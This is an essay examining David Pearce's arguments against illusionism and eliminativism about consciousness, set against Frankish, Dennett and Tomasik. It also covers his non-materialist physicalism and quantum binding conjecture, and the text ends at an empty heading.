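# David Pearce's critique of illusionism and eliminativism about consciousness

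## What illusionism claims and where Pearce disagrees

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes using technology to improve human biology. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that humans have a duty to abolish suffering in all sentient life, mainly through genetic engineering and drugs. That programme makes sense only if suffering is real. For many years, mostly in interviews, online posts and answers to readers' questions, Pearce has argued against philosophers who deny that the felt side of the mind exists.

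Suppose you put your hand on a hot stove. Nerves carry a signal to your brain, you snatch your hand away, and for a while afterwards you are careful around stoves. A scientist could in principle trace all of that from outside. But the burn also hurts, and the hurting seems to be something more than the signal and the behaviour. Philosophers call this felt side of a mental state, or what it is like to be in that state, phenomenal consciousness or simply experience. Its particular qualities, such as the hurt of a burn or the look of red, are called phenomenal properties or qualia. In *Quining Qualia*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) described qualia as "the ways things seem to us" before arguing that there are no such things. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "the hard problem of consciousness" to the question of how a brain could produce qualia.

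### Three claims in conflict

Much of the dispute turns on three claims:

1. Experience has felt qualities: pain really does hurt.
2. Everything is physical.
3. The physical is in itself without experience.

If a burn really hurts and everything is physical, then the pain is physical too. But the physical world is usually thought to consist of fields and particles that feel nothing, and a brain is a complicated arrangement of a very large number of them, so this view seems to leave out the pain.

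The contradiction also requires the premise that no arrangement of unfeeling things amounts to a feeling. Many physicalists reject this premise. They expect scientists to show that pain is a complex state of the brain, much as scientists showed that life is complex chemistry. They can therefore accept that the basic stuff of the world feels nothing while holding that some arrangements of it do feel. Pearce and the illusionists both think this position fails. Anyone who agrees with them has to reject one of the other premises.

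Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness, the felt qualities of experience, exists. They say it only seems to exist because introspection misrepresents what the brain is doing. Dualists reject the claim that everything is physical and add felt qualities to the world as a further ingredient. Pearce rejects the assumption that the physical is in itself without experience. As he told the writer Magnus Vinding in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), the equations of physics describe the world's structure but leave open the intrinsic nature of whatever has that structure. His working hypothesis, non-materialist physicalism, is that this intrinsic nature is experience. The ordinary view, materialist physicalism, is that everything is physical and the physical is without experience.

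A philosopher can give up two of the claims. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true. He accepts that it is an illusion but rejects physicalism.

### Frankish: what introspection gets wrong

The philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name "illusionism" and gave the view its standard statement in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He begins with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. A scientist who saw an apparent case could accept it and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force behind it, or suspect a trick and try to find out how the performer does it. Philosophers have the same three options with felt qualities. Frankish calls those who accept them and want new fundamental theory "radical realists", and those who accept them and expect existing science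 to explain them "conservative realists". Illusionists think felt qualities only seem to exist, and try to explain why they seem to. Pearce is a radical realist on this scheme, but an unusual one because he is also a physicalist. Most radical realists are not, though Frankish acknowledges in a footnote that the combination is possible.

The sensory state that the burn causes in your brain has many properties. It has a chemistry, carries information about where the damage is and how bad it is, grabs your attention and triggers fear. Roughly, the trick would be that introspection misses this detail and represents the whole state as one simple inner feel. Illusionists hold that no such feel exists. There is only what Frankish calls a quasi-phenomenal property, a physical property that typically causes people to represent themselves as having a feel. Frankish borrows a similar account of pain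 from the philosopher Georges Rey. We begin with a modest concept of pain, tied to information about intensity and location and to how people in pain behave. Then, reflecting on our own pains and other people's, we posit an inner quality behind it all.

In an interview, *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová, 2022), Frankish describes how he thinks the illusion arises. When we attend to a stimulus, the brain broadcasts information about it to the systems that govern belief, emotion, memory and planning, and these respond with many expectations and reactions. He suggests that humans also evolved a capacity to monitor their own reactions, because social animals benefit from telling one another how things have affected them. This monitoring gives them only rough information. They can recognise a burn and compare it with other sensations, but they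 can't discover that they are recognising a pattern of reactions, so they take it for a simple quality.

For Frankish, to be under the illusion of perceiving something is to undergo all the psychological effects that perceiving it would have had, including beliefs, emotions and memories, none of which has a felt quality either. People tend to picture an illusion as a show on an inner screen, but that would make the theory circular, because the show would itself have felt qualities. As with some optical illusions, knowing about this one doesn't dispel it. A convinced illusionist who burns a hand is still strongly inclined to judge that the pain has a felt quality.

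Frankish calls all this strong illusionism. Weak illusionists say only that introspection misleads us about what felt qualities are like. On their view, we take these qualities to be private, impossible to describe and known without error, when they are physical properties with none of these features, but they are still felt. Frankish doubts that this position is stable. He asks what "felt" can mean without those features, beyond "such as to make us judge that we feel something". If it means nothing more, weak illusionism has become strong illusionism. He concedes that the weak view "might equally be called weak realism".

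He has two main arguments for denying felt experience altogether. One uses the philosopher's zombie, a system that behaves as if conscious but has no experience. A zombie would insist that it has an inner life as sincerely as you do, and many opponents of physicalism grant that brain processes alone can explain why you insist on yours. If you would say and believe the same things whether or not you had experiences, your saying and believing them is poor evidence that you have any. The argument is a good one against dualists who think felt qualities have no physical effects. It is much weaker against Pearce, who thinks that experience is what physics describes, so that nobody could remove it and leave the behaviour unchanged.

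Frankish's other argument does apply to Pearce's view. Felt qualities resist physical explanation and appear from only one viewpoint, which Frankish takes to be marks of an illusion. He argues that if there is even a remote chance that we are wrong about them, the best explanation is that we are wrong. He thinks there is such a chance, because a felt quality could affect what we think or say only if the brain represented it, and representations can be false. Pearce has to reply that we cannot be wrong about whether we are in pain.

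Frankish chose not to call his view "eliminativism" because the label suggests three things he doesn't accept: that belief in felt qualities is merely a bad theory, which people would drop on hearing a better one; that everyday psychology, including beliefs and desires, should be rejected more broadly; and that talk of how things feel has no use. A theatregoer's remark that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking makes sense even though there was no anguish on the stage, and Frankish thinks everyday talk about the feel of a pain works in much the same way. He adds that scientists might do better to avoid the vocabulary.

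Illusionism replaces the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities and why that impression is so powerful. The explanation can't appeal to felt qualities anywhere, including in the introspective states that misrepresent experience. Frankish did not claim to have a finished answer in 2016, when he presented illusionism as a research programme, and his 2022 account was explicitly an outline. A critic can fairly say that the theory rests on an explanation nobody has yet supplied, though conservative realists are in the same position with the hard problem.

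### Dennett: reports as the data

Dennett, who died in 2024, was the best-known defender of this family of views, and Frankish drew on him heavily. Dennett's favourite comparison was with a computer's desktop. Its folders and icons correspond only loosely to anything inside the machine, yet a person can control the machine by moving them around. Dennett thought the contents of our inner lives are a similar "user illusion" that helps us manage ourselves but is a poor guide to what the brain is doing. He stressed that the comparison fails in one respect, because the brain has no inner user looking at a display. It has many unconscious subsystems with limited access to one another, and the illusion consists in the judgments people make about themselves.

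Dennett's method follows from this. He called it heterophenomenology, roughly the study of another person's experience from the outside, and explained it with a story about anthropologists who visit a tribe that believes in a forest god, Feenoman. The anthropologists record everything the believers tell them and treat Feenoman as a character defined by those beliefs, taking no position on whether anything real corresponds to him. Then they look for what causes the beliefs. Dennett wanted scientists to treat reports such as "it hurts" and "I see red" the same way. The speaker has authority over the description, as a novelist does over a character, but the description may not be true of anything in the speaker's brain.

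Critics object to Dennett's choice of data. Chalmers holds that scientists have to explain pain as well as reports of pain, and that Dennett's method leaves out the more important one, the pain. Frankish answers that any observation, including an observation of one's own mind, can be revised in light of theory. This disagreement about what counts as evidence underlies nearly everything else in the debate, and Pearce firmly sides with Chalmers.

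Dennett always rejected the charge that he denied consciousness. In 2018 the British philosopher Galen Strawson wrote that if Dennett was right, no one had ever really suffered. Dennett replied in the *New York Review of Books* that "of course, consciousness exists" but that it isn't what most people think it is. He argued that having an experience does not reveal its essential nature, just as having cancer does not make a patient an authority on cancer. In his view, the illusion is the conviction that we are directly acquainted with special inner properties.

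Strawson answered by quoting Dennett, who had written "We're all zombies" in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), with a footnote that called it desperately dishonest to quote the line out of context. In 2007 Dennett had also written that if materialism is true, "there are no real seemings". Strawson concluded that Dennett used the word "consciousness" for a set of abilities to take in information and act on it, all of which a zombie would have. This reading seems right, and Dennett might not have minded it much, since he thought the word had nothing further to stand for. But it means that his "of course" gives a realist very little, because he still denies that the burn has a felt quality over and above what it does in the brain and in behaviour.

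### What Pearce shares with the illusionists

Pearce told Vinding that anti-realists about consciousness rightly recognise that it is inconsistent with materialism, and he thinks they see this more clearly than most scientists do. In a Quora answer, Pearce (2015) wrote that if the account given in physics were correct, "then we would be p-zombies" (philosophers' zombies). But he thinks anti-realists are wrong to suppose that they can save physicalism only by denying their own experience.

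Pearce and Frankish agree that if everything is physical and the physical is in itself unfeeling, then nothing has felt qualities. Frankish accepts both premises and concludes that felt qualities are an illusion. Pearce takes the existence of pain to be beyond doubt, so he rejects the premise that the physical is unfeeling. Both also deny that new properties come into existence when matter becomes complex enough, and both refuse to abandon physicalism for dualism, which Pearce thinks would make the technological success of science a miracle.

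Other realists have noticed how close their views are to illusionism. Philip Goff believes that experience is a basic feature of matter. After a conference where most participants, including Frankish, were illusionists, he wrote in *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014) that his views were in one sense very close to Frankish's.

In his *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2019), Pearce said he was confident that consciousness is real but did not pretend to know whether non-materialist physicalism is true. His case against the illusionists therefore does not depend on that theory. If it proved false, he would still think they had denied the evidence, and he would need another way to account for it. Frankish thinks it is wildly extravagant to attribute experience to the basic physical entities, since this makes all physical causation a matter of felt qualities.

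### One label for several views

Pearce switches between the terms "anti-realists", "eliminativists" and "denialism", sometimes within a few sentences. *Consciousness Realism* (Vinding, 2016), an essay that Pearce edited and advised on, contains the fullest definitions from Pearce's circle. Vinding defines a realist as someone who holds that there are facts about the world as to whether someone is conscious and what their experience is like. An eliminativist, in his definition, holds that consciousness is not real and that there are no such facts.

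The loose usage is fair for Pearce's main purpose. He wants to know whether the hurt of a pain exists as a felt quality, and on that question Frankish and Dennett agree with self-described eliminativists. Frankish grants that one might call his view eliminativism about phenomenal consciousness, and that illusionists must say we are zombies in the technical sense. Pearce usually targets Dennett and Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, but an argument that felt pain is undeniable also applies to Frankish's view.

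Pearce treats his opponents as people who deny being in pain. He remarks that no radical eliminativist he knows of turns down painkillers, or an anaesthetic before surgery. This objection doesn't apply to Frankish, who says outright that people feel pain and that pain has powerful effects on them. He rejects only a theory of what feeling pain consists in. He can therefore take painkillers without contradicting his view, unless Pearce shows that pain without a felt quality would not be worth getting rid of. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) traces some of the moral alarm about his view to this same confusion between denying felt qualities and denying consciousness.

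The single label also obscures a difference over whether there are facts about who is conscious. Tomasik (2015), in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, proposes that we stop sorting systems into conscious and unconscious ones and look instead at what each can do. As Vinding reads him, that leaves nothing to discover about who is conscious, only a decision about how to use the word. Frankish is not committed to that view, because research can investigate whether an animal's brain broadcasts information in the right way, or monitors its own reactions, even if the boundaries turn out to be vague. He could accept Vinding's definition of realism as it stands, using "conscious" in his own sense. To exclude him, the definition would have to mention felt qualities explicitly.

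## Why Pearce holds that experience cannot be an illusion

A headache still hurts even if nothing is wrong with your head or you have misjudged the cause. In his *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce asked a correspondent what it would mean to call a headache an illusion, since "headaches and illusions alike are kinds of consciousness".

Pearce makes the same point about a mirage, in a passage that Vinding quotes. A traveller in the desert may see an oasis that isn't there, "but the mirage itself isn't illusory". He thinks that if nothing has felt qualities, there can't be an illusion of them either, because an illusory agony would still be something felt.

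Pearce makes this argument in passing remarks. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Something is an illusion only if there is a gap between how it appears and how it is.
2. With a raw feeling there is no such gap. If it seems to you that you are in agony, you are in agony.
3. It does sometimes seem to people that they are in agony.
4. So people sometimes are in agony, and their agony is not an illusion.

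The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends heavily on what "seem" means in premise 3. That premise looks obvious, and illusionists appear to grant it, since their theory is about how things seem.

The headache is a better example than the mirage. A mirage is bent light that a camera can photograph, so an illusionist can agree that the mirage is real without agreeing that the traveller has a felt experience of it.

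### Three claims of different strength

Pearce tends to run together three claims about experience:

- Some experience exists.
- Each experience is exactly as it seems to the person who has it.
- Experience reveals what the physical world is in itself.

To refute the illusionists, Pearce needs only the claim that some experience exists. That claim would still be true even if we were wrong about nearly everything else in our own minds.

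Pearce holds that a person can be wrong about the source of a pain but not about the pain itself. He writes, "If you believe you're undergoing terrible pain, then you're undergoing terrible pain." Someone might think that God is sending the pain as a punishment, but losing that belief wouldn't make it stop.

Dennett spent much of his career collecting cases where such mistakes look possible. For example, some patients on morphine report that they are still in pain but no longer mind it. According to an encyclopedia summary quoted by Wayfarer, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, Dennett concluded in 1978 that such cases show our ordinary concept of pain is flawed. The concept implies both that pain is awful by its nature and that nobody can be wrong about being in it, but either these patients are in pain that isn't awful or they are wrong about being in pain.

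In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett imagined two coffee tasters who have both stopped enjoying a coffee they used to love. One says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed. The other says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man can find out by introspection whether he is right.

Another of his examples comes from experiments on change blindness, in which people look at a picture where one part keeps changing colour, with a brief blank between versions. Many take some time to notice. Did their experience of the colour change before they noticed? If a realist says yes, they have to accept that our experiences can change without our knowing. Saying no makes the experience look like a product of the judgment, and if the realist doesn't know, it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

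These cases seriously weaken the claim that each experience is exactly as it seems, but they do much less to weaken the claim that some experience exists. The morphine patient is feeling something, however badly he describes it, and both coffee drinkers taste something. A realist can say that the colour experience changed unnoticed and give up the idea that we are infallible about our own minds. Pearce could retreat to the narrower claim that nobody attending to their own severe pain can be wrong about whether it hurts.

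Mistakes in introspection still matter indirectly, because if we know our experiences through a process that sometimes goes wrong, Pearce has to explain why it couldn't go wrong altogether. Local errors don't imply that everything is an error (people misjudge distances, but space exists), but he can no longer base his case on introspection being generally reliable.

Pearce's remark about believing you are in terrible pain is also odd for a realist. If believing it is enough to make it true, the pain seems to be nothing more than the belief. The philosopher Amber Ross argues that any view on which people's beliefs help to determine the facts about their experience is a form of illusionism. Pearce could reply that you believe you are in pain because you are, but he would then need to explain why the belief could never occur without the pain.

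The headache argument does not support the much stronger claim that experience reveals what the physical is in itself. Your headache could exist and hurt exactly as it seems to without showing you anything about the nature of an electron. Pearce would have to add that the headache is physical and that having it shows you its nature as well as its feel, and his account of physics depends on this addition.

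### Can something seem painful without a feeling?

In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to the commentators on his original paper, Frankish (2016) considers the complaint that illusionists deny what they should be explaining. He answers that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether felt qualities are real. The same charge applies to Pearce's argument, and it depends on an ambiguity in the word "seem".

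"Seem" can describe a felt appearance, as when the sky seems very blue, or only a judgment, as when a meeting seems to have been cancelled. Frankish uses the word in roughly the second way. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with a critic named Clark, he explains that having the "sense" that experiences have an indefinable character just means that "we are disposed to think and say that they do".

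Tomasik gives a toy example of how this might work, though he doesn't think real brains match it in detail. In the example, the parts of a brain send one another short text messages. The visual part sends a message that there is a dog in a park, and that the image has many colours and appears unified. The parts that handle thought and speech take the message as true, so the person sincerely insists on having a rich, unified picture of a dog, though no such picture exists in the brain. Tomasik's point is that an illusion requires only a false belief or some other false representation, and most philosophers agree that a brain can have those without felt experience.

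If "seem" in Pearce's argument describes a felt appearance, premise 2 is very plausible, because a felt appearance of agony is already agony. But premise 3 then becomes the claim that people have felt appearances, which illusionists deny. If "seem" describes a judgment, everyone accepts premise 3, but premise 2 becomes the claim that a judgment about one's own agony can never be false. Pearce needs an argument for that claim, and the mirage example doesn't provide one.

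Strawson made much the same argument against Dennett, who rejects premise 3 because he denies that there are "real seemings". Dennett compared our judgments about our experiences to a novel's sentences about its characters. Rabbit Angstrom, the hero of John Updike's novels, seems like a real person, but there isn't a ghostly Rabbit who does the seeming.

The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has an explanation for why Pearce's argument feels so compelling. He suggests that humans have an inborn theory of what an illusion is. On this theory, someone who has an illusion of an oasis is in the same state of mind as someone who really sees one, but no oasis is there. Applying the theory to pain leads to a contradiction, because someone with an illusion of pain would have to be in the same state of mind as someone in pain, and so would really be in pain. The idea that pain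 could be an illusion will therefore seem absurd to us, whether or not pain is one. Frankish likes this proposal, but acknowledges that it would only explain away the feeling that illusionism makes no sense, and wouldn't show that illusionism is true.

Pearce can answer that when he burns his hand, he is aware of the pain simply by having it, without applying a theory of illusions or judging anything. Philosophers call this kind of awareness direct acquaintance. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argues more carefully that if having an experience and being aware of it are the same thing, there is no step between them at which a mistake could occur.

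Frankish replies that he can't see how a physical property could reveal itself directly to a physical system, so our sense of direct acquaintance must be part of the illusion. But by "physical properties" he means the structures and dispositions that science describes from outside. On Pearce's view, experience is what has that structure, and nothing needs to detect a pain, because the pain is part of what the person is. So Frankish's objection works against Pearce only if Pearce is wrong about the physical world.

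Someone who is directly acquainted with their pain also believes, and says, that they are in pain. Frankish's point that representations can be false applies to that belief. Even if Pearce is right that the pain exists and that he is acquainted with it, he would still need to explain how the pain is connected to his beliefs so that he couldn't have the same beliefs without it.

Frankish says of the dispute over acquaintance that "we are close to bedrock here", and neither the realist's appeal to being in pain nor the illusionist's theory of representation seems able to settle it. Pearce's argument gives an illusionist no reason to change their mind, because it needs a premise that only a realist accepts. It does rule out the inner-screen version of illusionism, but Frankish and Dennett both avoid that version.

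### Is experience the evidence?

Pearce's (2015) second argument starts from science. When a physicist reads a dial, the dial she sees is part of her own experience, and she infers the dial on the bench. "Strictly, one's consciousness is the empirical evidence," he writes. He therefore argues that a physics inconsistent with consciousness contradicts the only evidence anyone has and "isn't even science". He thinks materialists understate the conflict when they call it the "Hard Problem", much as a creationist would by speaking of the "Hard Problem" of fossils.

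Illusionists can reply that evidence doesn't have to be felt, as long as the physicist's judgments about the dial are reliable. Frankish points out that he can be right that he is seeing a red postbox, where red is a property of its surface, but wrong that his experience has a reddish feel. People began by trusting their experience, used it to build science, and then found reasons to doubt some of what they had started with. In his view, this is a problem only for those who think knowledge needs a foundation that can't be revised.

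The comparison with fossils isn't quite fair either. A creationist and a biologist can look at the same fossil and agree that it is there. Pearce and Frankish agree that people have headaches and complain about them, but they disagree about whether a headache has a felt quality, and Pearce can't present that quality for both of them to examine.

Tomasik disputes the evidence itself. In the stronger of his two versions of eliminativism, we are not conscious but only think we are. He asks us to trace the steps in the brain that lead a person to say "I have qualia", and then to delete the step at which consciousness supposedly appears. The neurons still produce the same belief, so he thinks the deleted step contributed nothing to it. "No thought you have is guaranteed to be free from bugs," he writes, and he considers it simpler to suppose that our belief in a special inner quality is such a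 bug.

Vinding doesn't accept Tomasik's claim that realists treat consciousness as "metaphysically privileged", and he asks what the phrase means. More importantly, he says that consciousness is a thing to be explained, whereas Tomasik treats it as something realists add to explain other things. Scientists can't drop gravity, climate change or protein folding just because things would be simpler without them.

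Vinding is right that simplicity is no excuse for ignoring the facts, but his rejoinder works only if the facts both sides agree on already include a felt quality. Illusionists say they are changing the account of what pain is without denying that it occurs, just as physicists changed their account of gravity without denying that apples fall. Frankish accepts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's definition of consciousness by example, as the most obvious thing that pains, sights and tastes have in common and that, say, fingernail growth lacks. Both sides can agree to explain consciousness in that sense.

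Tomasik's deletion test, like Frankish's zombie argument, works only against someone who thinks consciousness is something in addition to the brain's activity, and Pearce does not think this.

Vinding also argues that denying consciousness is self-defeating, because our beliefs appear in consciousness and we must rely on it to express any doubt. This again assumes that having a belief involves felt experience, which Tomasik denies. Vinding claims only to be as sure of his own consciousness as he is that there are no square circles, not surer of it than of anything else.

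These arguments do not apply to Tomasik's milder version of eliminativism, which says that consciousness exists but the word is too confused to be useful. He compares the word to "élan vital", the life force that biologists once believed in. Living things do have a kind of vitality, but biologists have better ways to describe it. Pearce could accept that "consciousness" is a poor word and still maintain that his head hurts.

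### Painkillers and the value of suffering

Pearce likes to joke about someone in agony who turns down a doctor and asks for a philosopher. He also remarks that eliminativists accept anaesthesia, which shows that they care about pain but leaves open what pain is. An illusionist wants the anaesthetic because it prevents a state that would seize their attention, frighten them and make them desperate for it to stop.

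It is harder to explain why any of that should matter if nothing is felt. Vinding compares trying to relieve suffering without believing in consciousness to working hard to preserve unicorns. Pearce told his correspondents that he normally treats Tomasik as a realist, whatever Tomasik says, because he can't see how Tomasik's work on suffering would otherwise have any value.

The same worry motivated Strawson's attack on Dennett. Dennett thought that Strawson had confused a theory of suffering with suffering itself, and compared him to Christians who feared that society would collapse without belief in an immortal soul. "We don't need your kind of mind to preserve the meaning of our lives," he wrote. The comparison is partly right, since people did go on caring about one another after they stopped believing in the soul. But they could still give pain as their reason for caring, and Strawson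 objects that Dennett denies the pain too.

In his 2024 paper on the ethics of illusionism, Frankish tries to answer this complaint. When Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. Similarly, if someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain. Realists and illusionists can both point to that state and agree that it is bad. According to Frankish, it is bad because it disturbs our thoughts, makes us anxious and helpless, and creates an overwhelming desire for relief.

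Kammerer doubts that illusionists can avoid the difficulty so easily. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain possible. Piotr can't move or speak, and in the morning he remembers nothing and shows no after-effects. This seems terrible, and the obvious reason is how it feels. Kammerer then imagines a zombie twin whose brain goes through the same processes without any feeling. He grants that the twin's state is bad, but thinks it would be an amazing coincidence if it were exactly as bad as Piotr's.

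Frankish replies that we imagine the two cases differently. We imagine Piotr's pain by remembering our own worst pain and making it worse, but for the twin we picture only a few abstract desires and judgments, because we don't know how to picture the full complexity of a brain in agony. If illusionism is true, the pain we remembered was a state like the twin's, so we have imagined the same state twice and described it differently each time.

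Frankish also reverses the thought experiment, asking us to imagine a pain with its felt quality but without the usual reactions. You are not tense or distressed, your attention is free, you don't want the pain to stop, and you don't even believe that you are in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and he doubts that it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feeling.

This challenge is effective against anyone who thinks that the badness of pain lies wholly in a quality separate from pain's effects. It is less effective against Pearce, who doesn't separate the two, since he thinks pain moves us because of how it feels. He can agree that pain without any reactions makes little sense and still say that the reactions would harm nobody if they involved no feeling. Frankish's and Pearce's verdicts on the two cases both depend on what each thinks pain is.

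Even if Frankish were wrong about this, it wouldn't follow that felt qualities exist, because a theory can have terrible implications and still be true. Pearce would do better to argue that he is more certain that torture is bad than he is of any theory of the brain, so he should reject a theory on which torture harms nobody. This argument is reasonable, but it counts against illusionism only if illusionism does imply that torture harms nobody.

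Tomasik's eliminativism doesn't seem to have stopped him caring about suffering. He describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat: distress signals spread through its brain, stress hormones fill its body, and it searches for a way to escape. He says this description makes him feel almost as much empathy as thinking of the fish as having an agonising experience. But he admits that he was already committed to reducing suffering when he became an eliminativist, and that others might react differently. He also warns that people who look at brains purely as physical objects may start to value the complex or beautiful ones. He thinks we have to imagine ourselves in the victim's place to appreciate how awful torture is.

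## Pearce's own account of how experience fits into physics

Illusionists argue that anyone who insists that pain is really felt has to give up physicalism. Chalmers agrees and gives it up. Pearce thinks a realist about experience can remain a physicalist, because physicists have never shown that the physical is without experience.

### What the equations leave open

Physicists describe an electron by what it does. Its mass is its tendency to resist acceleration and attract other masses, and its charge is its tendency to push and pull on other charged things. Physicists describe those other things by what they do, too. This gives us a detailed account of how things are related, but not of what any of them is apart from those relations. The rules of chess likewise specify how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory.

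Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington made this point about a century ago. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff traces the modern view to Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), though he notes that Russell was not quite a panpsychist. Later philosophers, including Galen Strawson, added that we do know the intrinsic nature of one small part of the physical world. If your headache is a state of your brain, then by having it you know the intrinsic nature of part of your brain, and that nature is experience. The fields that make up your brain also make up everything else, and Pearce sees no reason why their nature should be different outside your skull.

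Pearce's intrinsic nature argument leads to what he calls non-materialist physicalism. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he takes up Stephen Hawking's question about what "breathes fire into the equations". He argues that a physicist who admits to having no idea what the fire is can't also insist that it isn't experience.

That is fair, but it shows only that realism and physicalism are compatible. The fire could equally be something unfelt that nobody can imagine, and a human brain is a small and unusual sample from which to generalise about the universe. Pearce generalises mainly because he thinks feeling could arise from unfeeling matter only by magic. Frankish would reject the sample itself, since he thinks introspection misrepresents the brain. The argument therefore doesn't refute illusionism, but it removes one of the main reasons for adopting it.

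If Pearce is right, there is no hard problem of how unfeeling matter produces experience, because there is no unfeeling matter. Zombies are impossible for the same reason. Pearce must still explain why a particular physical state feels the way it does. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, asks how a handful of basic physical properties could yield so many colours, smells and sounds. Pearce replies that the basic things are quantum fields, whose vast range of possible values encodes the different feels.

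Pearce admits that nobody knows which field values correspond to which experiences. Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism don't mention light, but physicists could make the connection because the equations predicted waves that travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, the known speed of light. Physicists have no comparable number to connect a field value with the smell of coffee. Pearce thinks we can find out what a state feels like only by being in it.

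Pearce distinguishes his view from panpsychism, which he regards as a kind of property dualism. In what the philosopher Lewtas calls mind-dust panpsychism, a quark has consciousness in addition to mass, charge and spin, and its consciousness need not be related to those other properties. Pearce says that the only properties are physical ones, and that they are experiential. But his position seems to differ little from what Chalmers calls "Russellian panpsychism", the view that experience plays the roles physicists describe. Pearce prefers the philosopher Grover Maxwell's term, "non-materialist physicalism", because "panpsychism" can suggest dualism. He also thinks that panpsychists have traditionally attributed minds to too many things. In his view, a hydrogen atom might involve a speck of experience, but neither it nor a rock has a mind.

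### Why experience must have effects

Epiphenomenalists believe that experience exists but has no physical effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their central motive is the idea that any physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. This leaves no causal role for non-physical experience.

Pearce objects that epiphenomena "couldn't cause us to discuss their existence". People write books about consciousness, and patients with electrodes in their brains tell researchers what they feel. If feelings had no effects, people would say the same things without them, and it would be hard to see how anyone could know about feelings. On Pearce's account, you pull your hand out of a flame because it hurts, and a scientist who traces the nerve signals and muscle contractions is describing the same process from outside.

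The objection is a good one against epiphenomenalists, but illusionists can accept it. They agree that something causes our talk about consciousness, and they think the cause is a brain state that we misdescribe.

Pearce's account also faces a difficulty, because the equations of physics determine what happens whatever the intrinsic nature of the things they describe. If the brain state that a burn produces felt like a warm bath, your hand would still jerk back, so it isn't obvious that the pain explains the movement. Pearce would say that this swap is impossible because the equations fix how each state feels, but he can't yet explain how.

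Pearce also accepts that a feeling can be physical without affecting what a system does. He thinks that if a digital computer's circuits contained specks of experience, the program would run the same way whatever the specks felt like. In his view, feelings play a role in animals because the animals' specks of experience are joined into a mind.

### How do you see one red ball?

Suppose a red ball rolls across the floor. Some neurons in your brain respond to its colour, others to its shape and others to its motion. Yet you see a single red, round, moving thing, and you see it together with the floor and the rest of the room. Pearce calls this phenomenal binding. Binding can partly fail. People with akinetopsia can't see motion, so the ball would seem to be in one place and then another. People with simultanagnosia see only one object at a time.

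Pearce supposes that each neuron has its own speck of experience. But if one neuron has a speck of red, another a speck of roundness and a third a speck of motion, it doesn't follow that anyone sees a red ball. The psychologist William James made the same point in 1890, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, none of them will be conscious of the whole sentence, however hard each thinks of his word. Pearce calls a system with only such separate experiences a micro-experiential zombie. So even if everything physical is experience, he still has to explain why we have minds.

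Neurons that respond to the same object often fire in synchrony, and one proposal is that the synchrony binds them. Pearce thinks this merely restates the problem, because the neurons are still separate cells, with gaps of 20 to 40 nanometres at their chemical synapses. If many people each felt a pinprick at the same moment, there wouldn't be one enormous mind in agony, and he doesn't think communicating with one another would create one.

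In their interview, Vinding and Pearce agree on the reasoning behind this, which is that a mind is both unified and physical, so some physical state must be unified in the same way. Many materialists would reject that inference. A sentence made of separate letters can describe one red ball, and perhaps a brain can represent one ball with separate neurons. Pearce considers a similar objection about video games, in which a character looks like a single figure although the code that produces it is structured very differently. He answers that the figure is unified only in the player's experience, and that the screen contains only pixels.

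A realist may find that convincing, but an illusionist won't. In Tomasik's toy example, one part of the brain signals to the others that the image is unified, but nothing in the brain has to be unified in that way. Binding is therefore mainly a problem for people who already accept that experience is real, and even they may not want to accept the rest of Pearce's account. Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that every theory of mind has trouble explaining how experiences combine, and suggests that we may be ignorant of some key facts.

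### The quantum conjecture

Pearce looks for the missing unity in quantum mechanics. A quantum bit can be in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of finding a 0 or a 1. On the usual reading, this is a single state that combines both values, called a superposition, and the bit has no definite value until it is measured. Several bits can also be entangled, so that no list of their separate states fully describes the whole.

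Pearce conjectures that the neurons responding to a ball's redness, roundness and motion are, for an extremely short time, in one joint superposition. This would be a single physical state rather than a collection of separate cells. If the physical is experience, that state would be a single experience, which he suggests is the experience of seeing the ball. Pearce mostly writes about superposition, but the neurons would also have to be entangled, because each could be in its own superposition without forming a whole with the others.

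The conjecture requires no new physics. Pearce assumes that the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, holds without exception, as it does in Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, by contrast, link consciousness to a collapse of the quantum state, which they need new laws to explain.

Superpositions are very fragile in a warm brain. Neurons constantly interact with the water and ions around them, which spreads the relations between the parts of a superposition into the surroundings. Pearce uses this process, called decoherence, to explain why a rock or a dreamlessly sleeping brain has no mind. But decoherence spreads entanglement more widely without destroying it, and Pearce accepts that the whole universe is, strictly speaking, one superposition. He doesn't think the universe is a mind, so physical unity can't be enough for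 one, and he needs a better account of why a mind ends roughly where a brain does.

Other physical states might also provide the unity. Vinding asked Pearce why synchronised electromagnetic fields wouldn't be enough, and the essay *Abandoning functionalism* describes field theories as an elegant solution to the binding problem. Pearce's immediate reply concerned incoherent light, whose phase varies at random, so it didn't really answer Vinding's question. He later said that only quantum coherent states have the right kind of unity.

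### How to test it

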